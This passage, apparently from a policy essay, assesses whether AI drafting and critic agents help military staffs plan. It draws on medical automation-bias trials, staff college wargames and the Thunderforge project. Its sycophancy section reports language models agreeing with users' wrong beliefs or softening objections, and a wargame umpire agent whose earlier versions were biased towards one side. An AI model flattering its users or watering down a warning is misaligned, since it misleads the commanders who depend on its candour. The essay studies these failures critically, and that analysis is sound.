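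The college judged success by whether students wrestled with the tool and learned from their mistakes, and Chapa and Cantu did not count errors in the plans. They advise making planners compare their own analysis with the model's throughout the process, which assumes that the planners have done one.

### Doctors with a draft in front of them

Better measurements come from medicine. Doctors, like staff officers, work under time pressure to write documents that other people will act on, and hospitals have for several years used software to draft them.

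The closest parallel to a validator's job is an experiment in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated record system, starting from drafts that appeared ready to send. The researchers had put errors in four of the 18 drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. No group wrote replies from scratch for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the doctors would have missed less by writing their own.

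*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewing a draft with writing without one, and the results favoured reviewing. At Kyoto University Hospital, 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients. Eight edited drafts by a language model, and nine worked from the same records with blank templates. Specialists who did not know which method a doctor had used scored the documents out of ten.

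| | Edited machine draft | Written by the doctor | Unedited machine draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The doctors improved the drafts a good deal, and on average their edited documents were better than those their colleagues wrote from scratch, though the difference was statistically clear only for the referral letters. Editing took about a minute less than writing for a summary and about a minute more for a letter, and either difference could be due to chance.

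This result calls for caution because Takayama and colleagues planted no errors, a single specialist scored each case, and the department had helped to develop the software. The task also suits a machine, since all the information for a summary is somewhere in the patient's record. Writing such a summary is more like listing the tasks in a division's order than deciding whether the division's plan will work.

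How much a reviewer catches seems to depend on the kind of error. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which 63.6 percent had clinically significant errors before human review and 7.8 percent afterwards. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 machine drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who did not was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but doctors who wrote notes on the same patients by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that writing a document yourself does not do much to prevent omissions.

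### When wrong advice looks well supported

A staff officer who receives a machine's estimate is in a similar position to a doctor who receives a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got deliberately wrong recommendations in three of the cases. They scored an average of about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the doctors who got no planted errors. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so knowing that models make mistakes did not fully protect them.

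Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors defer to a language model. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with sources attached, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

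In 48 decisions, the doctor's own answer was right and the model's was wrong. The doctor kept his answer in 23 of 25 cases when he thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when he thought at least one did. The questions may explain some of this difference, because a subtle question can easily produce both a tempting wrong answer and a source that seems to support it. Still, staffs should take the result seriously. An order-writing program that puts a paragraph number from the division's order beside each figure makes the figures easier to check, but an officer who sees the number may feel that someone has already checked.

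The harm can also be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. Pathologists did better with the software in 477 readings and worse in 32. The second number is low partly because the software's prediction was wrong in only 120 readings. By the strictest definition of harm, the software misled pathologists in 12 readings, about one in ten of those in which it could have.

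### What carries over to a tired staff

Staffs would most like to know about the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate beside each image. They did half the images under time pressure. The program's estimates made them more accurate on average, but in about 7 percent of cases they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

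When hurried, the experts relied more heavily on the program, which made these errors larger but no more frequent. Across the experiment, the program's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own figure did. An officer who thinks a convoy needs seven hours but reads "six hours" in a draft might likewise settle on about six and a half.

Experience and confidence in their unaided judgements both reduced the experts' reliance on the program. A brigade is therefore probably choosing the wrong person if it gives validation to its newest lieutenant because the software has made the task look clerical. The Fort Polk brigade assigned validation to its section chiefs.

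Neither Rosbach and colleagues nor Chanda and colleagues tested people who had gone a night without sleep. Their participants had also reached their own answer before they saw the machine's, which a validator often has not done. Chanda's doctors could therefore keep a right answer they already had. An officer who first sees the travel time in the draft has no estimate of his own to compare it with, so I would cautiously guess that these studies understate how hard it is for him to catch an error.

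Other differences favour the staff. A doctor usually signs a letter alone, whereas several sections read an order, battalion staffs read it again to write their own orders, and commanders walk through it at the rehearsal. These readers will find many contradictions, but they may all miss a wrong number that is consistent with the rest of the order.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This somewhat supports the captains' demand for named validators, whose superiors can later ask them why they passed a bad figure.

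### Time to check and knowledge of what to check

The case for software is that it saves time, but some flaws take time to find. A test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this, although its reviewers were language models, not people. Each faulty draft had one wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or a figure from another company. The experimenters limited how many figures a reviewer could look up in the sources.

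| Lookups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Looking up every figure caught every error, while reading alone caught none, because a wrong figure of this kind looks just like a right one. The experimenters assumed that a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a draft then takes 27 minutes, which saves time overall if more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contain an error. A missed error in a military order can get people killed, so checking would be worthwhile at a far lower error rate.

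Suppose a brigade's order contains 40 travel times and two of them are wrong. At three minutes each, an officer needs two hours to recalculate them all. If he has half an hour and picks ten at random, the chance that he finds neither error is

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56.

With one hour and 20 checks, the figure falls to about 24 percent. An hour or two is short compared with the time it takes to draft an order, so a brigade that saved five hours would easily have time for the full check. But it has to assign those hours to someone, or they will be spent in meetings.

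AI drafts may also save less time than staffs think. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. The AI drafts often missed clinical context, and in some cases could add to the clinicians' editing work. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI tools' suggestions and took 19 percent longer when they could use the tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved since early 2025, when these were made, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason to time staffs' work instead of asking them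 whether AI makes it faster.

The argument for having officers draft estimates themselves is that drafting teaches them which figures are doubtful. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers allowed a single lookup found the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have, so they had some idea where to look. An officer who has measured the route himself knows that the mountain road is the doubtful part and would recalculate the convoy using it first, whereas one who has only read the draft may spend his half-hour checking the motorway.

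Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The engineers who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner, and scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those who wrote the code themselves. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Among the engineers with the assistant, those who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it write everything. A lieutenant who learns supply planning from finished annexes may likewise learn less than one who writes them, especially about finding errors.

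A headquarters could also try to make reviewers think harder. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks with machine-written plans and drafts. They planted a flaw in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, some had to imagine a key step failing or changing, some did both, and the rest only clicked a button.

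People who named assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than those who imagined a change, but neither group clearly did better than the people who clicked the button. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group that named assumptions was less accurate than the group with no prompt, so the experiment is not strong evidence for either kind of question. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The Fort Polk executive officer asked what-if questions about an early breakthrough, and a staff may find such questions helpful without finding more flaws.

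### A trial with planted flaws

To separate time from knowledge, a trial would need at least three groups of staffs, formed by lot and given the same operation.

| Group | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Write the estimates and the order by hand | Eight hours |
| Unhurried reviewers | Correct a machine's draft | Eight hours |
| Hurried reviewers | Correct the same draft | Four hours |

Comparing the drafters with the unhurried reviewers would show what officers learn by writing, and comparing the two groups of reviewers would show how much a staff gains by spending the saved time on checking. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the protocol for the physicians' trial, offers a template, but every doctor in that trial received a model's advice. A military version has to include people who work without it.

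Staffs that write their own orders have no machine draft to check, so the organisers should hide some flaws in the documents that every staff receives. The planning table might give a road speed of 50 km/h while an engineer's report, forty pages later, gives 25. The order might send the reserve to two places at once, or require a crossing for which the brigade has half the bridging. Other flaws would go only into the machine's draft, including a reversed phase line, a wrong travel time and at least two missing tasks. Staffs that write their own orders will also make their own mistakes, so graders should count every serious flaw left in an order, whatever its source, without knowing which group wrote it. They should also count the correct passages that a staff wrongly changed, because a reviewer who distrusts everything will catch all the errors but also spoil much that was correct.

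An army could run such a trial. Suppose the shared documents contain ten flaws, and drafters notice 70 percent of them while reviewers notice 50 percent. If every flaw were a separate test, each group would need about 90 tests, or nine staffs, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But results from the same staff tend to be correlated, because some staffs are more careful than others. A modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the number by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 18 staffs per group. Three groups of four-person staffs would then take 216 officers, which a large staff college could find among a year's students. Detecting a difference half as large would take nearly four times as many.

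After the staffs hand in their orders, each officer should answer questions alone, without his papers, such as what happens if the road speed halves, which unit is the reserve, and what that unit can no longer do once it has moved. Counting flaws would not reveal this understanding, since a staff may hand in a clean order that none of its members could adjust at three in the morning. The organisers could also run half the staffs after a night without sleep, because brigades plan that way and nobody has tested it.

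One more group would be worth the expense. Its officers would calculate a few key figures, such as travel times, fuel and bridging, before opening the machine's draft, and then compare their figures with the draft's. If they caught as many flaws as the drafters, an army could have its officers spend perhaps an hour on these calculations first and let software write the rest of the order.

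## Can software supply the second estimate and the objection?

A headquarters can also have officers write the plan and software look for its faults. The software would have to produce estimates that can contradict the planners', and someone would have to act on the contradiction. Most of the 2025 and 2026 trials measured how fast staffs worked with language models, so their evidence on either task is partly incidental.

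### Sixty percent like a human brief

In the staff college exercise that Weist and Kepley described in Small Wars Journal in April 2026, fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours. Two students with language-model agents took two hours, an hour to set up the agents and an hour to run them. The total was about 70 officer-hours by hand and four with the agents. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from early 2025, inside Palantir's Vantage platform. To guard against bias, the students had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the instructions.

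The agents worked in a chain. Two read the order and its annexes and wrote the running estimates and the analysis of the enemy. A third combined their output into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. A fourth made the slides without access to the order. A mistake by either of the first two could therefore reach the commander's briefing unless a student noticed it.

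Weist and Kepley rated how closely the result matched the human brief, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. It scored 60 percent overall and 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw.

Such a score does not measure how many flaws a brief would catch. Suppose the brigade had only enough bridging for half the river, and the fourteen students overlooked this. A machine brief that also missed the shortage would match theirs, and one that pointed it out would lose marks. Weist and Kepley mention no flaw that one team found and the other missed.

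The machine brief also lacked risk assessments, which they traced to gaps in the instructions. One agent's duties included listing risks, though, so the request may have been lost at a later step. Once someone notices such a gap, another line of instructions will fix it. An experienced major would probably notice a missing risk paragraph because he has sat through so many briefings that had one, but he may not notice that a brief lacks something he has never thought to ask for.

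### A fuel shortfall in the sixth turn

A wargame at the same college on 12 November 2025 came closer to testing whether software finds errors. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by Williams, Joyce and other instructors and students, describes how 32 officers in two groups planned a Pacific campaign and played it out with a Vantage agent as umpire. The article does not name the underlying model. In each turn, the staff sections entered their units' tasks and positions in a spreadsheet, and the agent estimated losses, fuel stocks and what each side had discovered. The officers then took about a minute to check and correct the results.

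In the sixth turn, the agent reported a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers responsible for supply had not noticed. The software's separate calculation had caught a real flaw in a plan. Williams and colleagues credit the agent's ability to track consumption in more detail than officers could under time pressure. Finding the shortage apparently required only a running total of figures that were already available.

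They also report that groups with the agent found 40 percent more risks and branches (alternatives prepared in case events go differently). But those groups played nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand played one or two, so the groups with the agent found less than a third as many risks and branches per turn. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the additional risks were serious, and the people who reported the gain had helped build or run the tool.

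The officers repeatedly corrected the agent. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and some of its loss estimates were too optimistic. Versions without the later safeguards had favoured the American side. Such optimism is a serious weakness in a critic, because the plans that most need an objection often work only on optimistic assumptions.

### How critic agents work

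The Pentagon has a larger project of this kind. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for adopting commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that Anduril and Microsoft joined the project, and that its first users would be the American headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from an IEEE Spectrum article, describes several AI agents that criticise a war plan in parallel, each covering a different military domain, and flag weaknesses the planners may have neglected.

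Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes the design in three layers. A planner types a question in ordinary language. Agents translate it into commands for simulation programs, such as SAFE-SiM, which can model a campaign from the seabed to space. The agents then read the results and write a report, and they can run more simulations with different values.

In the fuel example, a supply agent would take the number of tankers, their load and the road speed of 50 km/h from the plan, and the simulation would show enough fuel on all three days. If instructed to vary each assumption, the agent would run the convoys again at 45 and 40 km/h and find that the plan fails below 48 km/h. This would add no information about the road itself, but it would show the planner that the plan depended on the road speed, and he could send an engineer to drive the route.

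The simulation also protects against some of a language model's weaknesses. A program that moves convoys along a road does the arithmetic the same way whatever the commander hopes to hear. But the model can still enter the wrong figures or misreport the results. In discussing the concerns of the project's leader, Bryce Goodman, the IEEE Spectrum article notes that a model might offer a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia.

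Scale AI writes that staffs in a crisis often drop rigorous modelling first, because the programs need specialists and can take days to run. If agents could run them in hours, a headquarters might get back a check that it now skips. But it would also rely less on the specialists, who might have noticed a badly set up simulation.

The company also describes staff estimates as part of the planning "paper trail", which existing models already complete easily. It wants Thunderforge to help with higher-level work, such as developing courses of action. But preparing the estimate is how a supply officer decides whether the plan can work. If the same system proposes and criticises the courses of action, the headquarters loses the main advantage of a red team, which is that its members did not write the plan.

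### What Thunderforge's backers claim

The Pacific headquarters first tried Thunderforge in mid-2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the command intended to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise that helps its component headquarters qualify as ready for combat. In January 2026 Scale AI still described it as a prototype under test at both headquarters. In May the Pentagon gave the company a $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support, five times the size of one from the previous September (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*).

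The strongest claim for the technology appears in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of 6 October, which relays a Breaking Defense item about agents in use at both headquarters through Thunderforge. According to the item, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same item describes a Scale AI e-book, and the 36 percent figure also appears in the title of *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a Defense One page sponsored by Scale AI.

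Control groups are a strength, but neither page names the research organisation or the model, or explains how quality was judged. If the judges looked for clear and complete documents, the result has the same limits as the staff college's score. Scale AI itself proposes, in its policy paper *Agentic Warfare*, that every major wargame with AI compare staffs with agents to staffs without them. The paper argues that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning speed, risk identification and performance under pressure.

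### Why nobody mentioned Taiwan

In the US Army War College exercise of 1 July 2025, on an imagined Chinese cyberattack, both the students and their software, Donovan, left out Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the scenario had not mentioned Taiwan either. Donovan was probably running GPT-4o, as it did in the college's Pacific game later that month.

The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied the machine. Yet they and Donovan had left out the same subject. An officer may therefore disagree with a draft's recommendation and still not notice what the draft leaves out.

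Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that no amount of prompting would have produced the missing insight, since nothing had made Taiwan relevant to the model. They did not test this, and it is probably too strong. GPT-4o could discuss Taiwan at length if asked, and a student who had not thought of Taiwan might have elicited the insight with a general question, such as what regional consequences the proposal had ignored. But the exercise's lead facilitator needed no such prompt, having seen earlier classes leave Taiwan out.

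The trials ran on different models, and their organisers measured different things.

| Trial | Model | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Staff college mission analysis | Equivalents of GPT-4.1 | Time, and likeness to a human brief |
| Staff college wargame, November 2025 | Not named | Turns played, risks listed, one fuel shortage |
| War College exercise, July 2025 | Donovan, probably with GPT-4o | One omission by students and software |
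| Tests behind the 36 percent claim | Not named | Time, and quality by an unstated standard |

Staffs now have other models to choose from. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI portal, alongside Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The older military trials can therefore show what went wrong with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but not whether a staff would have the same trouble today. Civilian experiments, some of them with newer models, provide better evidence on that question.

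### Does the model side with its user?

A critic is of little use if it agrees with whoever is asking. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to reward some agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven families of models in which users stated a wrong belief with phrases like "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

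Background information about the user can make this worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), giving models a stored profile of the user raised agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly in GPT-5.1. A planning agent's documents typically include the commander's intent and guidance, which contain a great deal of information about what he wants.

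Newer models seem more likely to soften an objection than to drop it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly on posts from an online forum for unpopular opinions. The researchers compared each model's independent judgement of a post with its reply to the person who wrote it. The replies moved towards agreement or no clear position, but rarely changed fully from disagreement to agreement. Claude and the older GPT-4o softened least, shifting from disagreement to partial agreement at rates of 17.6 and 13.2 percent respectively.

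Softening a judgement in a staff estimate can do as much harm as reversing it. "The plan fails if convoys average less than 48 km/h" might become "the plan is supportable with some risk to resupply", and a commander who likes the plan will read that as approval. Staffs can take a precaution from the experiment and ask the model to judge the plan without telling it who wrote the plan or which option the commander prefers.

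But even a flattering adviser can be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and others decided alone.

The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a user's first leaning than against it. Yet users moved away from their first leaning on average, and opposing groups ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, users' accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed beforehand predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

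The most likely explanation is that the five opposing arguments included some that people had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit shrank, but the chatbot still did not push people further towards their first leaning than deciding alone did. They also sent the opening questions to 54 other models and found about the same average level of sycophancy, with no clear rise over time.

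The result may not extend to the fictional Colonel Luddite. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had clicked a button to show their leaning a few minutes earlier, and nobody else knew what they had picked, whereas the colonel had spent days at a whiteboard in front of his staff. A major or captain who is undecided between two courses of action is more like those participants and would probably gain more from such a critic.

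### Three models with much the same errors

A headquarters with three companies' models on one portal could ask all three, but the models may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. It put the usual correlation for human forecasters at between 0.1 and 0.3.

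By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth only about 1.3. Agents that share a single model, as in the mission analysis exercise, are likely to be at least as similar as models from rival companies.

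Better models will not necessarily fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. A staff would probably get more independent criticism by giving each critic different information. An agent that reads the engineer's report on the road can contradict one that reads the planning table, even if both run on the same model.

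### Do people act on a machine's objection?

The evidence is thinnest on this question. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from a chatbot with no advice, so their experiment cannot show whether a colleague making the same arguments would have persuaded more people. None of the military trials compared software with a colleague either.

Older studies of simpler programs had mixed results. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which people gave more weight to numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. But in one of the experiments, national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues had found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on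 it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

If commanders react like the participants in Dietvorst's experiments, a few visible false alarms would discredit software that criticizes plans, as one false alarm discredited General Elazar in 1973. Commanders therefore need to know beforehand how often the software is likely to be wrong.

People may accept a machine's agreement more readily than its objection. In the War College's Pacific game, the player who said that the machine had called the plan okay was using its approval to defend work his team had already done, and an objection would have meant starting again. This is a single case, but Hitler likewise preferred Göring's promise about the Stalingrad airlift to his generals' warnings.

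An army could settle much of this with a fairly small experiment. Every commander would receive the same plan and the same objection. A third would get the objection from a named captain, a third from software, and a third from a captain who showed them the software's calculation. Some of the objections should be wrong, so that the organisers could see whether the evidence or its source persuaded commanders.

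The Fort Polk executive officer used something like the third arrangement with his machine-written questions, but the captains' account does not compare the answers to those questions with the answers to questions he thought of alone.

### An objector with no career

A software agent has a clear advantage over every objector in the historical cases because it has no promotion to lose and no officer writes its evaluation. General Gale kept quiet about Arnhem because Browning asked him to, and Sosabowski lost his command after the battle. An agent can also produce an unwelcome estimate at any hour.

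Software has no career to protect, but the experiments on sycophancy show that this does not make it candid. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP software to draft courses of action for battalions, and reported that it sometimes misread data and gave inconsistent results. A colonel who dislikes the software's first critique can also reword the prompt, run it again and show his general the mildest version. He can't do that with a captain, who will remember his own first objection. A headquarters that relies on software for critiques should therefore keep every version where the commander can see it.

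The second advantage is that an agent can repeat its estimate after every change, even overnight. But readers can miss the estimate that matters among many, or a correct objection deep in a long document. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Weist describes another staff college exercise, in which software played the headquarters above a division staff of 61 students. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged twenty pages, while in earlier years they had rarely run over three.

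In the same exercise, the organisers fed the software's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. That did no harm in an exercise, where the organisers decide what the enemy does. In a war, the software could make a wrong guess on Monday, receive it back as part of the record, and repeat it on Wednesday, and the two reports would seem to confirm each other.

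Software can also help an officer make his case when he lacks the expertise. The headquarters Weist describes was in practice one medical officer, who was no specialist in artillery or reconnaissance, but with the agent he could give the students guidance on both. Weist counts this as a success but warns that officers under time pressure may accept such guidance uncritically. A captain who brings a machine's figures to a specialist has the same difficulty, because the specialist will first ask where they came from.

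A captain will do better with a result he can rework by hand. The 48 km/h in the fuel example comes from one line of division, so even if he got it from an agent, he can check it in a minute and defend it to a colonel. He can't do that with a forecast from thousands of simulated battles. He would have to ask the colonel to trust the program, and the colonel may reasonably trust his own experience more.

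Nobody can hold the program responsible for a false alarm or a missed flaw, as they could the old German chief of staff. Its objection gains some weight if a staff section adopts it as a nonconcurrence, but a timid section chief can leave it out, just as he could leave out a lieutenant's objection.

An agent can use only the information people give it. An agent with access to both the captured Hamas plan and the reports of the drills might have found the match that V noticed. But Gedaliah, who kept Siman-Tov's two papers out of his report, could just as easily have kept them out of a database.
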